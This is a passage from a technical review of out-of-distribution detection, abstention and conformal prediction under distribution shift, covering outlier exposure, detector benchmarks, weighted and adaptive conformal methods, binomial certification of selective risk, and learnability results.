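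Li and colleagues remain sceptical of such repairs because different definitions of "typical" flag different inputs. They also give an example in which a better density model is a worse detector. Familiar inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and OOD inputs one with mean 2, both with a variance of 1. A perfect model of the familiar data has an AUROC of about 0.86, while a badly wrong model, centred far to the left, reaches 0.92 because it assigns lower density to inputs further right. This example is limited evidence, since the wrong model wins only because the OOD inputs lie to the right, which a developer wouldn't know. Their test on real ImageNet features is stronger evidence, as detection again improved steadily when they made the density model less accurate.

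### Training with outliers

If a detector fails because it doesn't know what to look for, a developer can give it examples. Outlier exposure uses a large and varied set of unrelated data as a stand-in for the unknown, as *AP-OOD* (2026) explains. The training loss gains a second term:

loss = average of CE(f(x), y) over familiar data + α × average of CE(f(x′), uniform) over outliers

CE is the cross-entropy, the usual penalty for assigning a low probability to the right label, and f here is the network's prediction. The second term penalises the network for spreading its probability unevenly over the classes when given an outlier x′, and α sets the weight of that penalty.

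Thulasidasan, Thapa and colleagues (2021), in *An Effective Baseline for Robustness to Distributional Shift*, add an abstention class to the classifier's K labels and train the classifier to assign every outlier to it. The system abstains when the probability of that class exceeds a threshold. On CIFAR-10, with 100,000 miscellaneous small images as outliers, a threshold that caught 95% of pictures of places raised false alarms on 0.22% of familiar images, compared with a published figure of 17.3% for outlier exposure. The advantage nearly disappeared on a harder test, telling house numbers from CIFAR-100 images, where the false-alarm rates were 40% with the abstention class and 43% with outlier exposure.

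Thulasidasan and colleagues conclude that training on known outliers often generalises to unknown ones. Li and colleagues found much less generalisation when they trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the outliers. The network detected bottles and cans as outliers but failed on hamsters and mice. The two results are compatible, because a hundred thousand varied outlier images probably include something similar to most test images, whereas cups and skyscrapers don't resemble a hamster.

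Outlier training therefore simplifies data collection more than it replaces it. The developer doesn't need detailed labels, and one collection of outliers can represent many conditions, but someone still has to choose outliers that resemble the inputs the system will receive. This is easier for photographs than for a car's laser scans. *Out-of-Distribution Detection in LiDAR Semantic Segmentation Using Epistemic Uncertainty from Hierarchical GMMs* (2025) notes that suitable data are often unavailable for such scans.

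The method can also make the classifier less accurate. Li and colleagues found that outlier exposure improved detection of most new classes but reduced accuracy by more than 10% on familiar classes in unfamiliar forms. Training had lowered the network's confidence on odd-looking images, even those of familiar classes. A developer who expects inputs to change mostly through fog and new cameras could end up with a less accurate model that abstains more often.

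### Unfamiliar images that look familiar

Detectors do worst on inputs that closely resemble a known class. Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) collected 655 such images from ImageNet's validation set in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*. Each was labeled as one of ImageNet's thousand classes but, on closer inspection, belonged to none of them. One image labeled "electric ray" shows a Denison barb, a small fish.

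When 21 post-hoc detectors were each tried on eight classifiers, the best combination missed 64.4% of the images. The EVA02-L classifier missed 65.0% with its best detector. Its best miss rate on NINCO, an earlier set of carefully checked out-of-distribution photographs, was 16.9%. Sampling error is less than four percentage points, so it can't explain the difference.

The 65% figure overstates how often detectors miss unfamiliar inputs in general, because human labellers had already misclassified these images. But the images are common enough to make up 1.3% of a validation set that researchers have used for years as a sample of familiar data.

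Rozumnyi and colleagues also tested models that match images with text, which can compare an image with the names of the known classes and with a second list of names for other things. The best miss rate was about 51% when a language model wrote the second list by suggesting 20 close relatives of each class. It fell to 6% when the researchers supplied the correct names of the unfamiliar objects, so the model could already tell the images apart when given the right names. Writing a list of names takes far less work than collecting photographs, but a person or another model still has to predict what will appear.

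### When the output is not a set of classes

Detectors built for classifiers can fail badly on other tasks. In *CURE-OOD*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested them on models that use CT scans to predict outcomes for patients with head and neck cancer. They trained one model for each combination of four outcomes and four scanner settings, 16 in all, and tested each on 100 scans with the usual setting and 100 with a different one.

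For overall survival, the energy score had an average AUROC of 0.41, so scans with the unfamiliar setting tended to score as more familiar than the others. With samples this small, a single AUROC is uncertain by about 0.08 either way. Some of the values below 0.5 could therefore be due to chance, though the lowest, 0.38 when exposure time changed, probably isn't.

Zhao and colleagues attribute the reversal to what the logits mean. In a classifier, a large logit is evidence for a class. Their survival models divide the future into eight intervals, and a large logit means high risk rather than a confident prediction. Most patients survive the early intervals, so training pushes the logits well below zero. On unfamiliar scans, the models tended to predict higher risk, which moved the logits closer to zero.

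If a familiar scan has logits of (−6, −4, −2) and an unfamiliar one has logits of (−3, −2, −1), their energies are 1.86 and 0.59. Lower energy is supposed to indicate a more familiar input, so the energy score wrongly flags the familiar scan.

Zhao and colleagues propose HazardDev, which adds up how far a patient's predicted risk exceeds the training average in each interval. Its average AUROC for overall survival is 0.587. Reversing the energy score would give 0.586, so most of HazardDev's gain over the energy score for overall survival may come from getting the direction right. HazardDev also relies on the model predicting higher risk for unfamiliar scans. It would rate a scan with an unusually low predicted risk as especially familiar, and it may flag a very ill patient whose scan is ordinary.

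The same experiments included unfamiliar inputs that the model handled well. Zhao and colleagues measured performance with the C-index, the share of comparable pairs of patients that a model ranks correctly by risk. When the scan slices were 2.5 mm thick instead of 2 mm, the C-index for overall survival fell only from 0.658 to 0.657. A perfect detector of thicker slices would have sent all of those scans to a doctor with almost no benefit.

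Changing the exposure time lowered the C-index by 0.04 for overall survival, but by 0.30, from 0.89 to 0.59, for the spread of cancer to distant parts of the body. HazardDev's AUROC was almost the same in both cases, at 0.62 and 0.65. How much the scanner change reduced performance depended on what the model was predicting, so a detector that measures only how unusual the scan is could not have predicted the difference.

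Across all 16 combinations, the correlation between HazardDev's AUROC and the loss of performance was 0.26. Sixteen points are too few to rule out a moderate relationship, but this result does not support using detectability as a measure of danger.

### What the detectors of 2026 gain

New post-hoc detectors still improve on the older scores, though the gains depend heavily on the classifier. *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Guglielmo and Masana, 2026) compared several detectors on ImageNet classifiers, with OOD images from five other datasets. ASH-S and SCALE are older methods that multiply the network's features by a factor before computing the energy.

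| Miss rate | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXt-B | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 50% | 93% | 88% |
| ASH-S | 35% | 100% | 99% |
| SCALE | 34% | 77% | 90% |
| Ranked Activation Shift | 41% | 45% | 55% |

SCALE is the best of the four on ResNet-50, an older type of network, but nearly useless on ViT-B/16, a vision transformer. Its scaling factor is e^r, where r is the sum of all the features divided by the sum of the largest ones. In ResNet-50 no feature is below zero, so r is always at least 1. The two newer designs allow negative features, which can make r small or negative, so the factor no longer measures what its inventors intended.

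Ranked Activation Shift avoids the problem by replacing the features' values while keeping their order. The largest feature gets the average value of the largest feature in the training data, the second largest gets the average value of the second largest, and so on. The method has no settings to tune and works tolerably on all three networks, though it isn't the best choice for ResNet-50.

Park, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection*, report smaller gains from a score based on how sharply the energy curves around an input's features. On average, the score improved the AUROC by 1.63% and the miss rate by 2.30% over earlier methods. Both improvements are modest compared with the 48-point gap between EVA02-L's miss rates on NINCO and Fi-ImageNet-1k.

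A ranking of detectors on one model is also a poor guide to how they will perform on another. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) compared detectors on 56 models and found that the particular pairing of model and detector accounted for more than 20% of the variation in performance. Training methods that raised a model's accuracy sometimes made detection worse. Developers therefore need to retest the detector whenever they retrain the model.

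### Combining a detector with an uncertainty score

A detector and an uncertainty score can catch different failures because novelty and error are different. Bomatter and Gouk tested both on a mixture in which half the brain recordings had the wrong sampling rate. The detector was Signal in the Noise, with a threshold meant to reject 1% of familiar recordings. The uncertainty score was the softmax confidence, recalibrated on familiar data, and the system abstained when confidence was below 60%.

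| Method | Answer rate | Accuracy on answers | Errors per 1,000 recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| No abstention | 100% | 67.5% | 325 |
| Uncertainty score | 89.2% | 69.3% | 274 |
| Detector | 49.5% | 80.7% | 96 |
| Both | 43.7% | 84.1% | 69 |

The classifier was right on 80.5% of the ordinary recordings and, by implication, about 54% of the altered ones, which is close to guessing. The detector removed nearly all the altered recordings, but on ordinary recordings alone it raised accuracy only from 80.5% to 80.8%. The uncertainty score raised it to 83.8%.

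This mixture suits the detector unusually well because the shift was severe, affected half the inputs and ruined the classifier's accuracy. A developer could also catch this fault by reading the sampling rate from the file. The detector is worth using for faults that nobody thought to check for.

Combining two scores helps less when both depend on the same features. Li and colleagues added a Mahalanobis distance to a softmax score from the same classifier and found no consistent improvement. Signal in the Noise uses a separate model trained on the recordings themselves, so that model can detect changes that the classifier's learned features don't reflect.

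A developer can measure the model's accuracy on the inputs a detector flags, and should add the detector if that accuracy is low. Suppose the threshold in Chow's rule is 90%, based on how harmful errors are compared with abstentions. If the model is right on 95% of a few hundred labelled examples of flagged inputs, the system should answer such inputs, but if it is right on only 60%, the system should hand them over. This check covers only the kinds of unfamiliar input that have appeared so far, so where errors do serious harm, a developer may reasonably have the system abstain on new kinds until there is evidence of how the model performs on them.

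The fallback also has to handle the false alarms from both scores. Two scores that each flag 5% of familiar inputs will together flag up to 10%. A developer with a fixed number of reviewers would have to set both thresholds to flag fewer inputs, and should favour whichever score prevents more errors per review.

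## Statistical guarantees and what distribution shift does to them

An uncertainty score can rank inputs from safe to risky, but the ranking alone doesn't limit how often the system is wrong. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues pioneered in the 1990s, turns a model's output into a set of candidate answers and guarantees a minimum rate at which that set contains the true one, however good or bad the model is. The guarantee assumes that deployment data follow the same distribution as the calibration data. After a distribution shift, the developer needs another basis for the guarantee, such as labels from the new conditions.

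### Split conformal prediction

The simplest version, split conformal prediction, starts with a trained model and a calibration set of labelled examples held out of training. For each example, the developer computes a nonconformity score, which is higher when the model's prediction fits the true answer less well. For a classifier, this can be one minus the probability the model gave to the correct label.

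Suppose the developer has 99 calibration scores and will accept a 10% error rate. The cut-off is then the 90th smallest score. For a new input, the system keeps every possible label that scores no higher than the cut-off. If the cut-off is 0.85, it keeps every label with a probability of at least 15%. A classifier that gives an object a 70% chance of being a pedestrian, 20% a cyclist and 10% a post would return the set {pedestrian, cyclist}.

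The proof relies on exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the 99 calibration examples and the new one is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution satisfy this. If there are no ties, exchangeability implies that the score of the new input's true answer is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. The set contains the true answer when at most 89 calibration scores are lower, which means a rank of 90 or below, so the probability that it does is exactly 90%.

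With n calibration scores and an error target of α, the cut-off is the ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉-th smallest score, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. Without ties, the set coverage, or probability that the set contains the true answer, then satisfies:

1 − α ≤ set coverage ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n + 1)

With eight scores and a 10% target, the threshold would be the ninth smallest score, which doesn't exist, so the set has to contain every possible answer. The guarantee also holds only on average over possible calibration sets. For one particular set of 99 scores, the set coverage typically differs from 90% by about three percentage points.

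A system can use these sets to abstain by answering only when the set contains a single label. But even if the sets have 90% coverage, fewer than 90% of the answers may be right. Suppose there are only two labels, and half the inputs get a set with one label while the other half get a set with both. A set with both labels always contains the right one, so all the misses occur on the half that the system answers. Misses on 10% of all inputs therefore make 20% of the answers wrong.

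### How an average hides a rare condition

Suppose the developer calibrates on familiar conditions, but 2% of the inputs in deployment come from conditions the data doesn't cover. The sets contain the true answer 90% of the time on covered inputs and never on uncovered ones. The overall set coverage is:

0.98 × 0.90 + 0.02 × 0 = 0.882

A fall in coverage from 90% to 88.2% is easy to overlook, even though the prediction sets are always wrong in the rare condition. The fall is smaller than the normal variation between calibration sets of 99 examples, and the developer would need more than 1,000 labelled examples from deployment before it was twice its standard error. If the model is also confident in the rare condition, its prediction sets there will contain a single wrong label and the system won't abstain.

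Calibrating on a random sample of deployment data may not help. If 2% of the calibration examples also come from the rare condition, the data are exchangeable and the 90% guarantee holds. But the system can meet that guarantee with 91.8% set coverage on the other inputs and zero on the rare ones. *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers* (2026) warns that average set coverage implies nothing about coverage within subgroups, even without a shift.

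A milder version of the problem appears in real data. Srivastava and Kassetty (2026), in *Abstention Spends Its Budget on Local Label Variance More Than on Novelty*, tested a model that predicts whether a molecule can pass from the blood into the brain. With a 90% target and no shift, set coverage was 93.0% overall but 78.7% for the molecules that can't, which made up about a quarter of the total.

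The usual fix is to compute a separate cut-off for each group. In another of their tests, this raised set coverage for the smaller class from 86.6% to 94.2%. It also nearly doubled the share of molecules that received both labels, from about 10% to 19%, so a system that abstains on those molecules would have handed over more of them. Separate cut-offs require the developer to name the groups in advance and label examples from each, with at least nine per group for a 10% error target. The groups can't be narrowed to single inputs, because a guarantee for each input would require uselessly large sets.

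### Reweighting the calibration data

Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, show how to restore the guarantee under covariate shift, where only the mix of inputs changes. Each calibration example gets a weight equal to the density ratio, which is how much more common such an input is in deployment than in calibration:

w(x) = p_deployment(x) / p_calibration(x)

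The new input also has a weight, but its true score is unknown, so the method treats that score as infinite. The cut-off is the smallest score for which the calibration examples at or below it have at least 90% of the total weight.

Suppose 90 of 100 calibration images are from daytime and 10 are from night, while deployment images are split evenly between the two. Each daytime image gets a weight of 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56, and each night image gets 0.5/0.1 = 5. The weighted sample represents the deployment mix, but ten images carry half the weight. A standard formula for the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², gives 36 instead of 100, so the results vary more from one calibration set to another.

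If only one of the 100 images were taken at night, its weight would be 50. A new night image would also have a weight of 50, which is a third of the total. The calibration scores would then have only two thirds of the weight, less than the 90% required, so the set would contain every possible answer and the system would abstain. If the calibration data contain no snow at all, the density ratio for snow is undefined because its denominator is zero, and the theorem doesn't apply. Reweighting can therefore correct for conditions that are too rare in the calibration data, but not for conditions that are absent.

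Tibshirani and colleagues tested weighted conformal prediction on 1,503 measurements of the noise made by aircraft wing sections, each with five input features. Without shift, ordinary conformal prediction produced sets that contained the true value 90.2% of the time. After the researchers resampled the test data to create a shift, this coverage fell to 82.2%. Weighting raised it to 90.8% with the correct weights and 91.0% with estimated weights.

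They estimated the weights by training a classifier to tell calibration inputs from deployment inputs. If the classifier gives an input a probability p̂ of coming from deployment, its weight is p̂/(1 − p̂). In about 2% of cases, one type of classifier gave a probability of 1, which implied an infinite weight, so they capped p̂ at 0.99. Their data had five features, and the shift came only from resampling existing data. Images have thousands of features, and *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) says that such ratios are difficult to estimate in high dimensions and that this is a major obstacle to practical use.

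Reweighting can also fail when more than the distribution of inputs has changed. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) describes a system that reweights automatically once an alarm signals a shift. In its experiments, all the calibration examples were harmless and all the examples after the shift were harmful. Reweighting harmless examples cannot show how the classifier scores harmful ones, and the paper acknowledges that this was not a pure covariate shift.

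*KMM-CP* (2026) combines reweighting with abstention. It restricts the guarantee to inputs for which it can estimate the density ratio reliably, and the system can hand the rest to a person, such as a clinician. This is sensible because the guarantee no longer extends to regions where the developer has no data. But the system first has to recognise inputs from those regions, which brings back the difficulties of OOD detection.

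### Bounding the loss by a distance

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, do not try to correct the shift. They limit how much set coverage it can remove. Their limit uses the total variation distance, d_TV, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. For independent examples:

loss of set coverage ≤ 2 Σ_i w̃_i · d_TV(example i, new example)

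Each w̃_i is the weight the developer chose for calibration example i, divided by one plus the sum of all the chosen weights. Unlike density ratios, the chosen weights are fixed before looking at the data.

In the 2% example, inputs from the uncovered condition have a probability of zero in calibration and 2% in deployment, so the distance is 0.02 and the formula allows coverage to fall by up to four percentage points. A tighter limit applies when all the calibration data come from a single distribution. *Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (2026) proves, for its own application, that the loss is no more than the distance itself. Coverage would then be at least 88%, just below the 88.2% in the example, so the bound is nearly tight. However, it applies only to average coverage, and coverage in the rare condition could still be zero.

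Barber and colleagues also prove a stronger version in which the distance is between the nonconformity scores instead of the raw data. This matters for images because a new camera may alter every pixel, making the distance between the images close to its maximum of 1, while the model's errors hardly change. But the developer needs labels to measure the scores in deployment.

The method is most useful for gradual drift. A developer can give recent examples more weight, for instance by multiplying the weight by 0.99 for each step into the past. On data from the Australian electricity market, ordinary conformal prediction fell far below its 90% target for a long stretch, while the weighted version stayed close to it. Weighting recent examples won't prepare a system for a condition that hasn't yet appeared in the data. Barber and colleagues say the result is meaningless when the distance is very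 large, and a developer usually can't measure the distance to a condition without samples of it.

### Adjusting the error level from later labels

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, make no assumption about the distribution and rely on feedback. The system predicts a set, later learns the true answer, and changes the error level it uses for the next prediction:

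α_(t+1) = α_t + γ(α − err_t)

Here α is the target error rate, α_t is the level at step t, γ is the step size, and err_t is 1 if the set missed the true answer and 0 if it didn't. With a 10% target and a step size of 0.005, as in the experiments, each miss lowers α_t by 0.0045 and makes the next set larger, while each success raises α_t by 0.0005. The changes balance when one set in ten misses.

Whatever the data do, after T predictions the average error rate differs from the target by at most:

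(max(α_1, 1 − α_1) + γ) / (Tγ)

If α_1 is also 10%, this is 181/T. The difference can therefore be as large as 18 percentage points after 1,000 predictions and 1.8 points after 10,000. A system that enters an unfamiliar condition could miss 23 times in a row before α_t fell below zero. The method then returns every possible answer, which guarantees that the correct one is included but doesn't help identify it.

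A system can meet its long-run average coverage target and still be useless. For example, it could return every possible answer nine times out of ten and an empty set the tenth time, which averages exactly 90% coverage. In the 2% example, the method could settle at the same average by including the right answer for 91.8% of covered inputs and none of the uncovered ones, just as ordinary conformal prediction can when it calibrates on deployment data.

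The update also needs the true answer to every prediction. Stocks suit the method because their actual prices become available automatically. Gibbs and Candès examined 12 stocks and highlighted four on which ordinary conformal prediction clearly failed, including Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. The adaptive method's coverage, averaged over two-year windows, stayed near 90% throughout. In medicine, however, a diagnosis may take months to confirm. Many abstaining systems also produce labels mainly for the cases they hand to people, while selective risk is measured on the cases they answer.

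Under larger shifts, maintaining average coverage can make prediction sets less useful. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026), a COVID-19 case study, found that set coverage was mostly near its 90% target in validation but ranged from 12% to 100% at test time. The adaptive method restored average coverage under severe shift, but its sets became much less informative. Two standard shift detectors detected shift on every task, so a developer couldn't use them to identify which guarantees had collapsed. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) argues that once prediction intervals are too wide to inform a decision, the system needs a reliable way to abstain.

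*Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (Siahkali, Verma and Gupta, 2026) proposes a method that calibrates on the model's own guesses for unlabelled deployment data, so it needs no new labels. The theory requires a limit on how much the appearance of each class changes. This limit is essential because a model that confidently calls every horse a car will also label the horses as cars during calibration. In experiments on small images, the method recovered some of the coverage lost under shift, but with larger prediction sets.

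### Which inputs a conformal system hands over

The most direct fix is to label examples from the new conditions and calibrate on them. Srivastava and Kassetty measured how much this helps using a second model, which predicts a molecule's lipophilicity (how readily it dissolves in fat). They tested it on about 830 molecules whose scaffold, or core structure, did not occur in the training data. The prediction set for this model is an interval of values. When they calibrated on 441 molecules with familiar scaffolds, the interval contained the true value 84.1% of the time. Calibrating on 428 molecules with unfamiliar scaffolds raised this to 90.4%, with the same model and test molecules.

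Yet this did not change which molecules the system would hand over, because the conformal step in their method widens every interval by the same amount. A system that abstains on the widest 20% of intervals therefore abstains on the same molecules before and after calibration. This follows from the algebra, so it holds for any model that uses this form of conformal prediction. Calibration improves the guarantee, but the ranking of inputs is still only as good as the original uncertainty score.

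In this case, the score did not reflect novelty well. Interval width correlated at 0.18 with how unfamiliar a molecule was and at 0.31 with how much the measured values varied among the most similar training molecules. Controlling for that variation reduced the correlation with unfamiliarity to 0.07. The model's errors, however, were more closely related to unfamiliarity (0.22) than to the variation (0.16), so the system gave unfamiliarity too little weight. Unfamiliarity and variation are hard to separate, because an unfamiliar molecule's nearest neighbours are less alike. The lipophilicity results also come from one dataset and one way of splitting it.

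Abstaining also didn't help the researchers choose molecules for the laboratory. When they picked the 124 with the highest predicted values, 61.5% were hits. When they removed the 20% with the widest intervals before picking, the hit rate fell to 59.1%. This test rewards finding the best molecules more than avoiding errors, so it doesn't directly measure safety, but it shows that a valid guarantee doesn't make abstention useful for every purpose.

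### Certifying the answers of an abstaining system

Conformal prediction limits misses over all inputs, whereas a developer who relies on abstention usually wants to limit selective risk. Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Available Guardrails*, do this with an exact binomial test. The developer first fixes the model, the score and the threshold, then collects a fresh labelled sample from the deployment distribution. Suppose the system answers n of these inputs and gets E wrong. If its true selective risk were α, the probability of E or fewer errors would be:

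P(at most E errors) = Σ_(i=0)^E C(n, i) · α^i · (1 − α)^(n−i)

C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i of the n answers. If this probability is at most δ, the developer can certify that selective risk is at most α. Under this rule, the probability of certifying a system whose selective risk exceeds α is at most δ.

For a risk limit of 10% and a δ of 5%, a system that makes no errors needs 29 answers to pass, since 0.9^29 is just under 5%. The rule of three, which approximates this calculation, gives 30. A system with a true selective risk of 5% needs 179 answers to have an 80% chance of passing. It can make up to 11 errors in those 179 answers and still pass, and about nine are expected.

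When a developer certifies several groups at once, each extra test is another chance to certify a bad system by luck. The developer therefore divides δ among the groups, which increases the amount of data needed.

| Groups | True selective risk | Answers needed per group | Answers needed in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 179 | 179 |
| 5 | 5% | 287 | 1,435 |
| 50 | 5% | 450 | 22,500 |
| 500 | 5% | 600 | 300,000 |
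| 50 | 9% | 13,407 | 670,350 |

The amount of data needed depends less on the number of groups than on the distance between the true risk and the limit. A system whose true risk is only slightly below the limit may be acceptable, but proving that it meets the limit takes about 30 times as much data per group as it would for a system well below the limit.

Even 179 answers can be hard to collect for a rare condition. If the condition accounts for 2% of the answered inputs, a random sample needs about 9,000 answers to include 179 from it. A system that is wrong on 30% of its answers in that condition and 4.5% elsewhere still has an overall selective risk of about 5%, so it would pass the single-group test as easily as a system that is equally reliable everywhere. To test the condition separately, the developer has to know about it and collect labelled examples of it, though probably far fewer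 than training would take.

Priye and colleagues also develop a way to merge groups so that the system can certify more of its traffic, but merging can hide a weak group inside a strong one. On HWU64, a dataset of requests to conversational assistants, forbidding merges between different scenarios reduced the certified answer rate by 17 to 25 percentage points.

A strict error limit can also leave the system able to answer few requests. In one of their tests, the language model Qwen2.5-14B chose the right software tool for 83% of requests. When they required at least 80% of its answers to be right, they could certify it to answer 79% of requests on average. When they required 90%, that share fell to 17%.

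### Certificates after a shift

A binomial certificate applies only to the distribution the labelled sample came from. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) offers a related guarantee and also claims no robustness to shift.

Priye and colleagues tested the effect of changing the mix of inputs on CLINC150, a dataset of requests to a virtual assistant. Some requests are out of scope, meaning that they match none of the tasks the assistant supports. When the researchers raised the share of these requests from 6.25% to 30% and kept the old thresholds, only 75.3% of the system's answers were right, against a target of 90%.

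Reweighting with the exact proportions repaired this, and 93.5% of the answers were right, but the system answered only 45.5% of requests. With estimated proportions, it answered 68.7% of requests, but only 86.7% of those answers were right, which was below the target. Reweighting could work because the calibration data already contained out-of-scope requests and only their share had changed.

*Certify or Refuse* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) studies how to certify a system on shifted inputs without labels from the new distribution. A system can keep its selective risk low by answering almost nothing, so the paper also requires a minimum answer rate. Its procedure issues a certificate only when it can establish both low selective risk and the minimum answer rate.

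In 1,024 simulated settings, the procedure issued 583 certificates when given the exact density ratios, and none of them was wrong. When it had to estimate the ratios, it issued only eight, again without a violation. A simpler method that treated its estimates as exact had statistically significant violations in 662 settings. In a more realistic test, the procedure was given labelled questions from SQuAD, which is based on Wikipedia articles, and did not certify a system for NewsQA, which is based on news stories. Withholding a certificate is much better than issuing a false one, but the developer still needs labels from the new distribution.

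Concept shift is harder to repair because the input distribution stays the same, so every density ratio equals 1 and reweighting does nothing. Priye and colleagues simulated this by turning a fraction of the system's confident correct answers into errors. At a severity of 5%, recalibrating on new labels brought the share of correct answers back to 91.3%, but the system then answered only 51.7% of requests. At 10%, they couldn't certify any threshold, so the system abstained on every request.

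A developer also has to notice the shift before collecting new labels. Priye and colleagues tested a monitor that labelled 5% of traffic and looked for changes at 40 checkpoints. It detected a concept shift with a severity of 2.5% only 11.3% of the time within 2,000 probes. Some missed shifts may be harmless, since a small shift can leave a system within its risk limit. But a system certified with little margin could exceed the limit and keep answering for a long time before anyone noticed. Labelling more traffic would shorten the delay, but the developer would have to pay for those labels for as long as the system was in use.

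## What can be proved about inputs the data never covered

Conformal guarantees do not extend to conditions missing from the calibration data, and no training method can guarantee correct answers there either. Suppose every closed lane in a car's training data has orange cones across it. Every training image then fits both the rule that orange cones close a lane and the rule that any line of objects does, so the data cannot be used to choose between them. The rules disagree about a lane with white barriers across it. Any answer the model gives there is wrong under one of the rules, and only abstaining avoids an error under both.

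Whether the data settle an input they never covered depends on which rules the developer considers possible. Suppose a robot must stop when an obstacle is closer than some fixed distance, and the data show that it should stop at 2 metres but not at 5. Under every distance rule that fits the data, the robot must also stop at 1 metre, even if no training example was that close. Only distances between 2 and 5 metres remain undecided. Stronger assumptions settle more inputs, but the guarantee then holds only if those assumptions are true.

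Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, warn that a system that abstains wherever the rules that fit the data disagree can end up abstaining on everything, even without a shift. Suppose exactly one of a million items is defective, and the data show that 1,000 particular serial numbers are fine. Any other number could be the defective one, so the system would abstain on all the others, although answering "fine" every time would cause at most one error.

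### When unfamiliar inputs can be detected

A system could abstain on every input from outside the training distribution, but a finite sample doesn't show where that distribution ends. An input that falls between the training examples may be an ordinary one that the sample missed, or it may come from outside the distribution.

Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) proved in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* that no algorithm that sees only familiar data can approach the best possible detector for every combination of familiar and OOD distributions, however large its sample grows. One obstacle is overlap between the two distributions. If 10% of familiar images and 50% of OOD images are identical grey blurs, a detector that flags the blurs raises false alarms on 10% of familiar images, while one that accepts them misses half the OOD images. Flagging causes fewer errors only if more than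 one in six deployment images is OOD, and the training data contain no information about that share.

*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) shows that out-of-distribution detection can be impossible to learn even when the in-distribution and out-of-distribution data don't overlap. For detectors built from fully connected neural networks, such detection is learnable in general only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but there are about 10^7,398 possible images of the small size used in CIFAR-10, and the theorem guarantees success only as the sample size grows without limit.

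A more practical result applies when the number of possible familiar distributions is finite. Detection is then learnable if and only if one detector can perform nearly optimally on the familiar data and on every OOD distribution that might accompany it. Fang and colleagues conclude that developers should not expect a single detector to work everywhere.

*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) uses a weaker standard of learnability, which lets the necessary sample size depend on the distribution. Even by that standard, a lack of overlap between in-distribution and OOD data is not enough to guarantee that OOD detection is learnable, but further assumptions help.

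| Assumption about familiar and OOD inputs | Is detection learnable? | Is one sample size enough for every case? |
|---|---|---|
| They never overlap | No | No |
| A known minimum distance separates them | Yes | If the familiar region has a known maximum size |
| They never overlap, and one of the densities is smooth to a known degree | Yes | If the familiar region has a known maximum size |
| They never overlap, and the familiar inputs have a density on a convex region, one without dents or holes | Yes | No |

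If every OOD input is known to be at least some minimum distance from the familiar region, the detector can accept any input closer than that to a training example and flag the rest. It then accepts no OOD inputs, and false alarms become rarer as the training examples fill the familiar region. This is a nearest-neighbour detector, so the theorem helps explain why such detectors can work. But the number of examples needed to fill a region can grow exponentially with the number of features. A grid with ten points along each feature has 100 points for two features and ten billion for ten. The distance must also exist in the features the detector uses, which isn't the case if a network gives a horse the same features as a car.

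### Bounding errors with unlabelled inputs

Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, make no assumption about how the inputs shift. Instead, they give the learner a sample of deployment inputs without labels. Their algorithm, Rejectron, works like this:

1. Train a classifier h on the labelled data.
2. Search for another classifier g, from the same class of rules, that agrees with h on every training example but disagrees with it on more than a share ε of the deployment sample, not counting inputs already rejected.
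3. If there is one, reject every input on which g and h disagree, and go back to step 2.
4. If there isn't, stop and let h answer everything that remains.

The correct rule is in the class and agrees with h on the training data. If h were still wrong on more than a fraction ε of the deployment sample, the correct rule would qualify as g, so the algorithm would not have stopped. Rejectron also never rejects a training example, so it will seldom reject new inputs from the training distribution.

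The serial numbers show why the unlabelled sample matters. A rule that marks one particular number as defective disagrees with h on a single item, so Rejectron ignores the rule and keeps answering. If someone submits that item thousands of times, the disagreement exceeds ε and Rejectron rejects the item. A detector that examines one input at a time cannot detect the repetition.

Let n be the number of labelled examples, with an equal number of unlabelled ones. Let d be the VC dimension of the class, which is the largest number of inputs that its rules can label in every possible way. With probability at least 1 − δ, Rejectron rejects at most a share ε* of inputs from the training distribution and makes errors on at most 2ε* of deployment inputs, where:

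ε* = √(8d ln(2n)/n) + 8 ln(16/δ)/n

A linear classifier with ten features has a VC dimension of 11. With a million examples of each kind and 95% confidence, ε* is 3.6%, so the errors are at most 7.2%. If the VC dimension were a million, which is modest for a modern network, reducing ε* to 10% would take about 20 billion labelled examples. The theorem therefore gives no useful bound for such a network, but the method could still work, because bounds of this kind are usually far too pessimistic for neural networks.

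The 7.2% is a share of all deployment inputs, including those the system rejects. If the system answers only a tenth of them, its selective risk could be as high as 72%. The system could also be wrong on every input from a condition that makes up 2% of deployment without violating the guarantee. Protecting a rare condition requires either an ε* well below the condition's frequency or a separate unlabelled sample of that condition.

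The theorem limits rejections only on the training distribution. In deployment, the limit rises by the total variation distance between the training and deployment distributions, so a system in an entirely new environment may abstain on everything. The guarantee also requires that the correct rule belong to the class and stay the same in deployment. If instead the best rule in the class has an error rate of η on both distributions, errors and rejections together can reach √η, ignoring a constant factor. With an η of 1%, they could total about 10%.

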